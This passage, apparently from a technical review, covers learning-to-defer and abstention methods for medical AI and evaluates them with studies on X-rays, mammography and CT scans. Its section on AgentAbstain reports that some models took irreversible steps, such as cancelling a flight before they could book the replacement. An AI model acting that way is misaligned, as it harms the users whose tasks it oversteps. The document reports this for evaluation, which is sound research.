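defer when P(M = Y | x) ≥ the highest P(Y = y | x).

If we replace the expert's error with a constant c, we get Chow's rule back. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) treats abstention as deferral to a single expert with a fixed penalty. Developers can also add a charge for the expert's time. With a charge of 0.05 per decision, the system in the example would still hand over case B, where the expert's advantage is 10 percentage points, but would keep a case where the advantage was only 3 points.

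The expert may also have information that the system lacks. A doctor can see that a patient looks ill, while the system has only the X-ray. The system must estimate the doctor's chance of being right from the X-ray alone. It can learn that doctors do well on a certain kind of image without having the information that helps them.

### Why training needs a substitute

A neural network learns through many small adjustments, each in the direction that lowers the loss. The joint loss counts errors, and a small adjustment usually changes no decision at all, so the count stays the same and gives no direction. Developers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute. Mozannar and Sontag give the network one output for each possible answer and an extra output for "defer", and convert the outputs into shares, s, that add up to 1. For a training case with true answer Y and expert decision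 M,

surrogate loss = − log s_Y(x) − 1{M = Y} · log s_defer(x)

The first term is small when the true answer has a large share. The second term applies only if the expert was right, and it is small when "defer" has a large share. In use, the system defers if "defer" has the largest share.

A surrogate is consistent if minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the real loss. We can check the surrogate on the two cases, assuming each has two possible answers. It is lowest when the shares are proportional to the probability of each answer and the expert's chance of being right. For case B these are 0.85, 0.15 and 0.95, which add up to 1.95. The likelier answer gets 0.85/1.95 = 0.44 and "defer" gets 0.95/1.95 = 0.49, so the system defers. For case A they are 0.70, 0.30 and 0.60. The likelier answer gets 0.44 and "defer" gets 0.38, so the system answers. According to Mozannar and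 Sontag, the loss that Madras and colleagues used was not consistent.

Consistency is a limited guarantee because it assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any pattern. A more obvious method is also consistent. It trains a classifier and, separately, a second model that predicts when the expert is right, then defers to the expert when the second model is more confident than the classifier. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail with a limited model. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the classifier can draw only a straight boundary. The classifier tries to fit both groups and fits neither when trained alone, but with joint training it can leave the larger group to the expert and specialise in the other. Their own loss can also fail with a limited model. Mao reports that Mozannar and others showed in 2023 that it can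 miss a perfect division of labour between the classifier and the expert.

### A fixed model and several experts

Joint training is not an option for a hospital that has bought a finished model. In the two-stage form of learning to defer, developers train the model and freeze it, then train a separate router that sends each case to one of several experts. The frozen model counts as one of the experts. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, write the loss as

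L(r) = E[ Σₖ cₖ(X, Y) · 1{r(X) = k} ]

where r(x) is the expert the router picks and cₖ is the cost of picking expert k. The cost can be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, or it can include a fee. Suppose that on some X-ray the model is right with probability 84%, a junior radiologist with probability 88% and a senior one with probability 95%. If the fees are 0, 0.01 and 0.10, the expected costs are 0.16, 0.13 and 0.15, and the X-ray should go to the junior radiologist. This loss also needs a surrogate, which raises the router's score for each expert who would have got the training case right.

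A frozen model cannot specialise in the cases that human experts find hard, so the router can only use the strengths the model already has. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes not training a router either, and instead using conformal prediction to choose among experts.

### What each rule needs to know

| Rule | About the system | About the people |
|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | Accurate probabilities | One price for every abstention |
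| Fixed coverage | A correct ordering of cases by risk | How many cases they can decide |
| Certified cut-off | Labelled cases from the population it will serve | Nothing |
| Learning to defer | Its chance of being right on each case | Their past decisions on cases with known answers |

Learning to defer is the most demanding method because it needs the input, the expert's decision and the right answer for each training case. Ordinary hospital records often lack a right answer that is independent of the expert. If the only label on an X-ray is the radiologist's own report, the radiologist is correct by definition, and a system trained on such records would learn to defer every case. This is less of a problem in breast screening, where a biopsy can show whether a recall was justified, but women who are not recalled usually have no biopsy.

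The standard form also requires every expert to decide every training case, which few hospitals could afford. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, treat the missing decisions as hidden variables. Their algorithm estimates what each expert would have decided, retrains the system on those estimates, and repeats the two steps. On a set of tissue images with two human experts, accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage was 89.5% with complete records. After they deleted 70% of each expert's decisions, it was 88.4%, compared with 87.1% for a simpler method that ignores the missing decisions. On photographs with two simulated experts, accuracy fell from 75.4% to 71.2% with their algorithm and to 67.7% with the simpler method. The algorithm needs a separate model of each expert, so it requires a lot of computation for a large department.

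Nguyen and colleagues also address a side effect of picking the best expert for each case: the best expert gets more than an equal share of the work. With three experts for the tissue images, nearly half of all cases went to the one who was 99% accurate. Sharing the cases evenly lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 96.4%. That seems a small loss, especially since the 99% was measured before that expert took on nearly half the cases, and a heavier workload could lower it. The paper mentions a radiologist who made a misdiagnosis on a day with 162 cases, when the average was 50.

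DeSalvo and colleagues reduce the number of expert decisions that training requires. For each training case, their algorithm picks one expert at random. The probability that it asks this expert for a decision depends on how much the routers still under consideration disagree. It gives more weight to decisions it was unlikely to ask for, so that the final estimates are not skewed. In their experiments, it matched the accuracy of the standard method with fewer than 40% of the queries.

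Even complete records go out of date. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in which specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. If the person's accuracy on case B fell from 95% to 80% by noon, the system, which is 85% accurate on such cases, should stop handing them over. The paper's system allows for such changes by estimating the expert's current accuracy from recent results. It gets those results only for cases it deferred, and only once someone has checked them, so a system that stops deferring to a tired radiologist also stops getting evidence that she has recovered. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, the paper's system beat a version that ignored time, but the experts and their fatigue were simulated.

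### Choosing what advice to supply

Recent theory also covers what information the expert should get. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that choose both an expert and a source of advice, such as a retrieved document or an extra set of data. For each expert, the best policy finds the advice option, including no advice, with the lowest combined total of expected errors and fees. It then compares the experts on that total. An expert who does worse unaided can therefore be the right choice if the advice helps enough.

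Their paper gives an example of an inconsistent surrogate. Suppose the first expert costs 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while the second costs 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. But one natural surrogate multiplies a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the advice, and one version of it ends up scoring each expert at twice the square root of the product of the two costs. The first expert scores 0.60 and the second 0.40, so the system picks the second for its lower score. The first expert's score is higher because it includes the cost of using advice, even though the best choice doesn't use any.

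Montreuil and colleagues handle records with missing advice by using a reference expert, whose unaided answer is available for every case. Suppose the reference expert errs on 20% of cases, and a second expert, given advice, errs on 10% of the cases the reference expert gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. The second expert's overall error rate is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. Every record, including those without the advice, helps to estimate the reference expert's error rate. The gains over the older method were small (an average loss of 0.576 against 0.584 on a fact-checking task), and all the experts in these tests were machine-learning models.

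Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, work out the corresponding rule for withheld advice. They define the value of information for a case as

VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

where r₀ is the person's expected loss without the advice and r₁ is the expected loss with it. The system should show the advice only when this value is positive. If it can show advice on at most a share B of cases, it should choose those with the highest values, which again gives a cut-off at a quantile. In the invented hospital with 1,000 cases, the value is −6 percentage points on the 200 hard cases and +4 on the rest, so the system should stay silent on the 200. The model's confidence does not appear in the formula at all.

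To estimate both losses, researchers need decisions on the same cases from people who saw the advice and people who did not, data that almost no workplace routinely collects. Giacchetta and colleagues ran two user studies in which their learned policy did at least as well as letting people choose when to see the advice, though the benefit varied between tasks. People seemed to follow advice less when it appeared automatically than when they had asked for it. The theory also assumes that each decision depends only on what the person is shown in that case, so it does not cover a clinician who has learned from earlier cases what it tends to mean when the system gives no advice.

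## Can systems tell which cases they will get wrong?

The first premise of the safety argument holds only if the system makes errors more often on low-confidence cases than on others. Whether it does depends on how developers estimate confidence and how closely the cases in use resemble the ones they tested on.

### Ways of estimating confidence

The estimate that takes the least computation is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. A classifier computes a raw score for each answer on its list and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so a case that fits none of the answers can still get a high probability for one of them. Training also keeps pushing the probability of the right answer towards 1, even on examples the model already gets right, which is one reason the probability of the chosen answer tends to be too high.

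Developers can train several copies of a model from different random starting points and measure how much their answers vary. The copies tend to disagree on kinds of cases that were rare in the training data. But they can all agree on a wrong answer, because they learned from the same data.

A third method measures how far a case lies from the training data, or how many similar cases the training data contained, without considering the system's answer. It misses ambiguous cases, and it also gives high confidence to familiar-looking cases whose correct answer has changed since training.

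It is harder to tell when a language model will be wrong, because it writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *OmniMed-Jev* points out that the model's probabilities are for the next token, not the decision. A model might split its probability between "pleural effusion" and "fluid around the lung", which mean the same thing, and neither number is its probability that the patient has the condition. Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence, but the reply is more generated text and may not reflect how likely the model is to be right. They can also ask the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree, but this doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

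*OmniMed-Jev* compares two versions of one medical model trained on the same images. One writes its answers as text, and the other gives a probability for every option on a list. The text version's probabilities were calculated by scoring the text of each option and rescaling the scores to add up to 1. Accuracy was similar, but on chest X-ray findings the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers was 0.30 for the text version and 0.01 for the list version. On naming the tissue or organ in an image, the gaps were 0.26 and 0.08. The output format may not explain the whole difference, because the list version also got more training signal from each image. Both versions were tested only on images from the same sources as the training images.

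Calibration can also vary within one model. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that the reliability of language models' uncertainty estimates depends on the clinical specialty and the type of question. A single threshold could therefore produce different error rates in cardiology and dermatology.

### Liver tumours on scans from other hospitals

Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026), in *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models...*, tested model confidence on outside data. They trained three models of different designs to outline liver tumours on CT scans, using scans from 103 patients in one collection, all treated for liver cancer. They ran the models unchanged on 118 scans in a public collection from seven other institutions, where most tumours were untreated.

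The Dice coefficient measures how closely each outline matches an expert's reference outline. It is twice the volume the two outlines share divided by the sum of their volumes, so it is 0 if they don't overlap and 1 if they are identical. The best model, a convolutional network, averaged 0.685 on patients held out from its own collection and 0.366 on the outside scans.

The researchers ranked the outside scans by the average probability inside the outlined tumour and removed the lowest-ranked first. They assigned zero confidence to scans where the model marked no tumour. The table gives results for the convolutional network.

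| Coverage | Mean overlap | Scans with no overlap | Mean overlap, removing only blank outputs | Mean overlap, perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.366 | 28.8% | 0.366 | 0.366 |
| 80% | 0.459 | 11.7% | 0.450 | 0.460 |
| 70% | 0.516 | 7.2% | 0.450 | 0.521 |
| 50% | 0.627 | 0% | 0.450 | 0.664 |

Random deferral would leave the overlap at about 0.366 on average at any coverage. To compare whole curves, the researchers averaged the shortfall from perfect overlap across coverage levels from 30% to 100%. The average shortfall was 0.633 for random deferral, 0.456 for ranking by confidence and 0.436 for a perfect ranking, so confidence achieved about 90% of the largest possible improvement over random deferral. The first premise held well here, on unfamiliar scans and with a poorly calibrated model.

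Nearly all of the gain down to 80% coverage, though, came from removing the 22 blank outputs. Every scan in the test contained a tumour, so a blank output was always wrong. In a hospital, many scans have no tumour and a blank output is often right. Handing over every blank output would send radiologists every scan of a healthy liver that the system had read correctly.

Deferral also worked mainly by handing over scans with small tumours. At 70% coverage, the median tumour volume was 1.9 mL in the 35 scans handed over and 27 mL in the scans the system kept. Of the scans handed over, 66% had less than 5 mL of tumour. Scans with this little tumour made up 31.4% of the outside scans but only 1.9% of the training scans, and the network missed about two in three of these small tumours completely. The system identified many of its failures but got no better at finding small tumours, and it still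 kept about 14 of the 37 scans that had them.

The transformer, another of the three designs, was much worse at identifying its failures. At 50% coverage, its mean overlap was only 0.392. It never gave a blank output, but on 26 of the 118 scans its outline missed the tumour entirely. The highest probability it gave on each of those scans averaged 0.98, and in one it marked the spleen as a tumour with a probability of 0.999. In the convolutional network's complete failures, the highest probability averaged 0.41, which Kutlu and colleagues describe as hesitating while wrong. This average is low partly by definition, because 22 of the 34 complete failures were blank outputs, meaning that no point on the scan reached a probability of 0.5.

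Using several models did not solve the problem either. The three designs mostly failed on the same scans, and averaging their probabilities never beat the best single model. If every model misses a tumour, their disagreement is unlikely to reveal it.

The convolutional network was overconfident on the 118 scans but mostly underconfident on 15 scans from another hospital, so a correction for the overconfidence would have made the underconfidence worse.

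### Google's mammography system in London

A threshold can also go out of date. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a live test of Google's mammography system at 12 NHS screening sites in London, belonging to two screening services. The system read 9,266 women's images alongside the usual human readers, without affecting anyone's care. The researchers had chosen each service's cut-off using images taken around 2016, and the live test began in late 2023. The system didn't abstain, and the cut-off was for recalling women, but an abstention threshold is also a cut-off on a score.

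The system recalled 6.5% of women on the older images, which came from five services. In the first weeks of live use it recalled 11.3% at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers raised the cut-offs, aiming to keep the system within two percentage points of the human rate. Its rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, while the human readers recalled 4.7% at both services. The second service was still well above the target.

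The system could still tell cancers from normal images as well as before, scoring a breast with cancer above one without about 98% of the time in both the old and the live images. But a given score no longer meant the same thing. One likely cause was newer equipment. Even among the older images, the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of machine, against 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. The human readers had also become less likely to recall healthy women, and the mix of cases had changed.

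Setting a confidence threshold in advance doesn't guarantee a particular workload or error rate. Kutlu and colleagues chose thresholds that kept 70% of the 15 scans from one hospital, then applied them to the other 118. The convolutional network kept 78%, but the transformer kept only 41%, so with the transformer radiologists would have received 59% of the scans instead of the planned 30%. A department would notice the extra work within days. A change in the data that raised the system's confidence would be more dangerous, because the system would keep cases it used to hand over and staff would see only a lighter workload.

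### When a higher threshold helps

In London, moving the cut-off was a reasonable repair because the ranking still worked. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* gives the exact condition under which raising a confidence threshold steadily improves results. Let c(x) be the system's confidence on case x, and let acc(x) be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy on the cases the system keeps is

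SA(t) = E[acc(X) | c(X) ≥ t]

and it never falls as the threshold t rises if and only if, for every a < b,

E[acc(X) | a ≤ c(X) < b] ≤ E[acc(X) | c(X) ≥ b].

For accuracy never to fall as the confidence threshold rises, the system must be no more accurate within any band of confidence than it is above that band. Accuracy above a is a weighted average of accuracy in the band from a to b and accuracy above b, so raising the threshold from a to b can lower accuracy only if the system is more accurate in that band than above it.

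Suppose a system sorts 300 cases by confidence into three equal bands and gets 60% right in the lowest, 90% in the middle and 80% in the highest. Its accuracy on all 300 is 77%. Handing over the lowest band raises accuracy on the rest to 85%, but handing over the middle band as well lowers it to 80%. The paper calls the middle band an inversion zone. Developers can look for one before deployment by sorting cases with known answers into bands and comparing accuracy across them. If they find one, they can merge the bands that are out of order or build a better score.

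In one of the paper's tests, a model assigned each of 10,000 hospital stays to one of 12 care pathways. Accuracy rose from 35% on all the stays to 64% at 23% coverage, 86% at 8% and 93% at 3%, with no inversions. The confidence score identified the stays the model was more likely to get right, but a hospital that wanted 93% accuracy would have to hand 97% of the stays to human experts.

As the paper acknowledges, the condition requires little more than that confidence reflect accuracy. The paper's more useful claim is about when this is likely to happen. It distinguishes structural uncertainty, which comes from too little data, from contextual uncertainty, which comes from changes the data doesn't capture. The evidence comes from a system that predicted how many stars a user would give a film, with confidence based on how many earlier ratings it had. The figures below are typical errors in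 stars, measured as the root mean square.

| Share of predictions withheld | New users | Later ratings by known users and films |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.027 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 |
| 15% | 1.021 | 1.028 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 |

For new users, the main problem was missing data, and withholding more predictions reduced the error at every step. For later ratings, the problem was that tastes had changed. Withholding a quarter of the predictions left a larger error than withholding none, because a long rating history doesn't show whether someone's taste has changed.

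Resetting the threshold did not help. The researchers divided the later ratings into four periods and updated the threshold using each preceding period. With 15% of predictions withheld, the average error was 1.032, compared with 1.028 when they left the threshold alone. Using disagreement among five models as the confidence score did help. The error fell from 1.024 to 1.001 as the share of predictions withheld rose to 25%, with one small increase along the way. Differences this small on one set of film ratings are weak evidence for a general rule, and nobody tested the system on live users. But the same reasoning applies in hospitals, where a new threshold can correct for a scanner that shifts every score by a similar amount, but not for scores that no longer rank cases by their error.

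### Whether language models abstain when they should

Tests in 2026 found that language models are bad at deciding when to abstain without an external threshold, though users often expect them to do so. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from medical multiple-choice questions and gave them to five leading models. The models still chose an answer on 55% to 81% of 500 questions from one exam set and 53% to 82% of 490 from another. They also gave inappropriate answers to 78% of 191 questions that physicians had written to trick them. Prompts that stressed safety reduced these failures but did not eliminate them.

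Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, also removed the right answer and added an "I abstain" option, which they described as a safety-critical choice. Models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, found that offering such an option made models abstain more safely and helped far more than using a larger model or advanced prompting. Both results can be true if the option helps but models still answer far too often.

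One explanation, proposed by Kalai and colleagues in 2025 and summarised in *No One Size Fits All* (2026), is that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can never lower the score.

One possible remedy is to state the rule in the prompt, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is at least 90% confident. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a study in which four leading models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than a model that abstained on everything would have. Other studies the paper cites got better results by measuring the model's confidence and applying the threshold afterwards. These results favour keeping the threshold outside the model, where a hospital can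 also test it on held-out cases.

The same weakness appears when models act instead of answering questions. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The model should act in one version of each task, but in the other a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting records, means it should refuse or ask for clarification. A model passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and a random policy scores at most 25%.

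The 17 models tested included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%. Some models detected the problem only after taking an irreversible step, such as cancelling a flight when they couldn't book the replacement. Newer models may do better, but Liu and colleagues found that skill at abstaining was largely independent of skill at the tasks, so greater general ability is weak evidence of better abstention.

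*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on 6,069 robot instructions, each paired with an image. The models abstained on 41.3% of the instructions that referred to a missing object, but on only 2.6% of those that could have meant more than one object. More reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Within the GPT 5.4 family, higher reasoning settings led to less abstention.

An unsure clinician can also ask another question, and *Decide, Ask, or Defer* gave models that option. It showed each model 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the information on 50 synthetic patients, for a total of 200 situations. Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician, but were not told how much information was still hidden. In 137 of the 200 situations, the three models did not all choose the same action. When shown all the information, Gemini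 gave a diagnosis 92% of the time, while Qwen asked for more in half the cases, although nothing was left to reveal. GPT ran with its reasoning switched off, so the settings may explain some of the differences between the models.

For Qwen, the researchers also ran the same situations with only two choices, decide or abstain. It made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones, and abstained 63 times. When it could also ask for more information, it made 78 correct diagnoses and 30 wrong ones. The error rate among its diagnoses rose from 23% to 28%, even though it made fewer. Part of the drop in diagnoses came from cases where it asked for information that did not exist, which the test counted as no decision.

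The additional facts Qwen selected were not clearly more useful than random ones. If anything, they made the model more likely to give a diagnosis (68% of the time, against 57% after a random fact) without making its diagnoses more accurate (about 65% were right, against 67%).

### What monitoring can reveal

A hospital can see each day how many cases its system hands over and how the confidence scores are distributed. If it records the answer the system would have given on each handed-over case, it can also compare that answer with the expert's. None of this measures selective risk, because under automatic routing nobody reviews the cases the system keeps. The hospital may discover a confident error only when a patient returns with symptoms.

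The London researchers noticed the shift because humans were still reading every mammogram, which let the researchers compare the human recall rate with the system's. They used recall rates because the cancer outcomes were not yet known, and even recall rates varied considerably from week to week. A hospital that introduces routing loses this comparison for the cases the system decides alone.

A hospital could still check some of its system's confident decisions by sending a random sample of those cases to experts who don't see the system's answers. For example, if the hospital receives 1,000 images a day and its system decides 800 of them with a 5% error rate, experts could read 20 of the 800 each day. After 25 days they would have read 500 images and should have found about 25 errors. If the error rate had risen to 8%, they would have found about 40, enough of a difference to justify an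 investigation.

Rare errors are much harder to find this way. The London test included 73 cancers among 9,266 women, or about eight per thousand. If a routing system missed one cancer in every thousand women it cleared, a sample of 500 would probably contain none. The expert might also miss a cancer in the sample. In the part of their study that used older images, Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months to count the cancers that screening had missed, and a threshold could drift several times in that period.

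## Do people decide the handed-over cases better?

The second premise is that people, with the time and skill they have at work, decide the handed-over cases better than the system would. If people got the same cases wrong, deferral would not help, even if the system identified its own errors perfectly. People's average accuracy is not enough to test this premise, because the cases a system hands over are not typical of their work.

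### Shared difficulty and complementarity

Some of the cases a system hands over are also hard for people. If a patient moves during an X-ray, for example, the blur hides the edge of the lung from both the model and the radiologist. People are less likely to share the difficulty when a case is novel only to the system. A classifier trained on summer pictures may fail to recognize a dog in the snow, but few people would hesitate over it.

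Complementarity means that the system and the person err on different cases. In the invented hospital, the system would get 60 of the 200 handed-over cases wrong, and people get 40 wrong. Suppose both are wrong on 30 of them. Deferral then corrects 30 of the system's errors and introduces 10 new ones, for a net reduction of 20. In general,

reduction in errors = cases only the system gets wrong − cases only the person gets wrong

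A routing rule can't correct cases that both the system and the people get wrong, so these cases limit how much a better rule could help. In this example, a perfect rule would leave 30 errors. If the system were also wrong on all 40 cases the people got wrong, deferral would still prevent 20 errors, but a perfect rule would leave 40.

In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023) compared how nine physicians and a model identified signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a lung condition that kills about 40% of patients, on 414 chest X-rays. The physicians and the model had difficulty with some of the same X-rays, but they also had complementary strengths. The last column below is derived from the other two.

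| | All X-rays | The 21% on which the model was unsure | The other 79% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 84.7% | 59.6% | 91% |
| Physicians' accuracy | 80.8% | 69.8% | 84% |

The X-rays the model was uncertain about were also harder for the physicians, who were 14 percentage points less accurate on them than on the rest. But the model's accuracy dropped by more than 30 points, so deferral still helped. The break-even formula gives a gain of 0.208 × (0.698 − 0.596), or about 2 points, which agrees with the observed combined accuracy of 86.9%. When physicians read first and the model decided the cases they were unsure of, accuracy reached only 82.4%. The physicians were unsure of just 5.6% of the X-rays but wrong about far more.

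Part of the physicians' advantage may have come from reviewing other clinical details about each patient, which the model lacked. There was also no independent test for the syndrome. Farzaneh and colleagues counted a physician's reading as right when it matched the combined judgement of the other eight, so a physician who noticed a sign that most of the others missed would have been marked wrong.

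People and models can also be better at diagnosing different types of disease. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025), a study of liver scarring, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. If a difference like this is stable, a hospital can use it without measuring confidence on individual scans.

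### CoDoC

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), an add-on for a finished diagnostic model. Google researchers tested it in the usual way, by combining a model's answers with decisions that clinicians had already recorded.

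CoDoC decides whether to hand over a case using only the model's score. It learns from the scores, clinicians' decisions and true diagnoses of past cases. It estimates how often the model and the clinicians are right at each score, then hands over cases in the range of scores where the clinicians are right more often. Because there may be few cancers to learn from, it smooths the estimates so that one unusual case can't shift the range much. With plenty of past cases, it performed almost identically to a simpler search for thresholds that another team had tried on German screening data.

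The main test used mammograms of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. Britain uses double reading, in which two people read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements.

| Arrangement | Cancers detected | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% |
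| CoDoC with first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% |

CoDoC with double reading did slightly better than double reading alone on both measures and cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives, although the percentages in the table imply about 20%.

The study also describes CoDoC with the first reader as more accurate than double reading, at 15% of one reader's workload. But it detected about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers, a drop of 3.2 percentage points. In the study's statistical tests, a loss of up to five points counted as "non-inferior", which seems generous for missed cancers.

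A second test covered 23,954 people screened for tuberculosis in Dhaka, where a chest X-ray helps decide who gets a laboratory test. All five commercial AI systems tested did better overall than the radiologists, but CoDoC improved three of them. It raised the share of people correctly cleared by 1.7 to 5 percentage points, with a radiologist reading roughly one X-ray in three or four.

CoDoC did not improve the two most accurate systems. The researchers tested whether any rule based on those systems' scores could have done so. They let CoDoC hand over up to ten separate ranges of scores and fitted those ranges to the test answers. Even then, it barely improved on the systems alone. A hospital could run the same check on its own past cases before adopting deferral. A poor result would rule out only rules based on the score alone, since a rule that also used the image might still find cases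 where radiologists do better.

Google DeepMind (2023) called the settings in these tests "hypothetical". The clinicians had made their decisions during ordinary work, not while working through cases that a system had handed over.

### Chest X-rays read with and without advice

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* used Collab-CXR, a public set of 324 chest X-rays that radiologists read both with and without AI advice. Up to ten radiologists judged how likely each finding was, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, and the study used the 14 findings that also had AI predictions. No radiologist read every X-ray, so the researchers pooled the readings into one unaided and one aided judgement for each finding on each X-ray.

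| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pooled radiologists, unaided | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Pooled radiologists with AI advice | 92.3% |
| Ordinary learning to defer | 92.0% |
| Learning to defer with optional advice | 97.5% |

Ordinary learning to defer, in which a router sent each case to either the AI or the unaided radiologists, did no better than the AI alone. The researchers suspect that the router overfitted, learning accidental patterns from too little data. When the router could also send radiologists a case with the AI's advice, accuracy rose to 97.5% and radiologists decided 38.2% of cases.

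This large gain seems to come from matching findings to readers, so it doesn't show that people do better on the cases a system is unsure of. One version of the router received only the name of the finding, with no image or AI output, and it also reached 97.5% accuracy. That version has to treat every X-ray the same way for a given finding. For example, it might send every question about fractures to an aided radiologist and every question about fluid to the AI. A hospital could do the same matching with a list of 14 rules. Adding image features to this version lowered its accuracy to 94.4%.

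The 5.5-point gain is also puzzlingly large, given that advice raised the radiologists' average accuracy by only 0.4 points. If choosing between the AI and unaided radiologists gains nothing, advice must have helped a lot on some findings and done almost as much harm on others. That is possible, but 324 images is a small sample for establishing it.

Pooling makes the result harder to apply, because a hospital hands a case to one radiologist, not to several whose judgements are combined. The 38.2% figure may also overstate the time saved. The router assigns each finding on each X-ray separately, and an X-ray with 14 findings to judge could easily have at least one that needs a radiologist. The radiologist would then have to open most of the images, even if only to judge a few findings on each.

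The researchers repeated the test on two larger sets of X-rays. Accuracy was 98.8% and 96.9% with optional advice, against 95.0% and 95.3% with ordinary learning to defer. The unaided readings were real, but the researchers simulated the AI's answers and the aided readings by randomly flipping some of the correct answers, at a rate that depended on the finding. The simulated AI was therefore no more likely to err on a blurred image than on a sharp one. In real deferral, images that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too, and the simulation removes most of this shared difficulty.

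### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

Once a system is in use, a hospital can estimate the effect of deferral from the decisions people make on the cases they receive. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) describe two ways to do this in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*.

The simpler way is to also run the model on the handed-over cases, without using its answers. The effect of deferral on those cases is the people's accuracy minus the model's, which is m − h in the earlier notation. Researchers more often report the change in the whole system's accuracy, which is much smaller when few cases are handed over. For example, a gain of 30 points on a tenth of the cases raises overall accuracy by 3 points.

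Palomba and colleagues compared people's accuracy with the model's on standard research datasets. On posts that might be hate speech, people were 1.9 percentage points more accurate than the model overall, but 29.5 points more accurate on the tenth of posts that the system ranked highest for deferral. On pictures of galaxies, the model was generally better than people. Deferral lowered accuracy on the handed-over pictures when the model decided less than 70% of all pictures itself, and it brought no statistically reliable gain when the model decided more.

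The other method works when nobody can see what the model would have answered on the handed-over cases, for instance because its owner won't release those answers. It is called regression discontinuity. Suppose a system scores each case for how much it would benefit from a human decision and hands over every case that scores 0.70 or more. Cases at 0.69 and 0.71 should be nearly alike, but the model decides the first and a person decides the second. If 80% of decisions are right just below the threshold and 88% just above it, deferral adds about 8 points of accuracy for cases at the threshold. With K for the score, κ for the threshold and T equal to 1 if the final decision is right and 0 if it is wrong, the effect is

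τ = lim(k↓κ) E[T | K = k] − lim(k↑κ) E[T | K = k]

where the first limit approaches the threshold from above and the second from below. In practice, researchers fit a line to the cases on each side and measure the gap between the two lines at the threshold.

The method assumes that the accuracy of people and of the model would each change smoothly with the score if there were no threshold. It also requires that only the decision-maker changes at the threshold. If the hospital also orders a second scan for every handed-over patient, the gap will include the benefit of the scan.

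The estimate applies only to cases near the threshold, so it is most useful for deciding whether to move the threshold. The system should hand over slightly more cases if the effect is positive and fewer if it is negative. At the best threshold the effect is close to zero, so a hospital that finds no effect may have set its threshold well. Deferral could still help greatly on cases far above the threshold.

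On the real datasets, most of the estimated effects at the threshold were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Palomba and colleagues suggest this is partly because the test sets were small. In the example above, with 100 cases on each side, the 8-point gap would have a margin of error of about 10 points. The hospital would also need the true answer for cases the model decided alone, which may take months of follow-up.

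Both methods assume that handing over one case doesn't affect the outcome of another. This assumption can fail when staff have limited time, because each extra case leaves them less time for the rest. The comparison at the threshold measures how well people do at their current workload, but can't predict how well they would do if the hospital moved the threshold far enough to double that workload.

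### Queues, workload limits and missing specialists

Small increases in the number of handed-over cases can cause long delays. In the simplest queueing model, cases arrive at random and vary in how long they take, and the average time from arrival to decision is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

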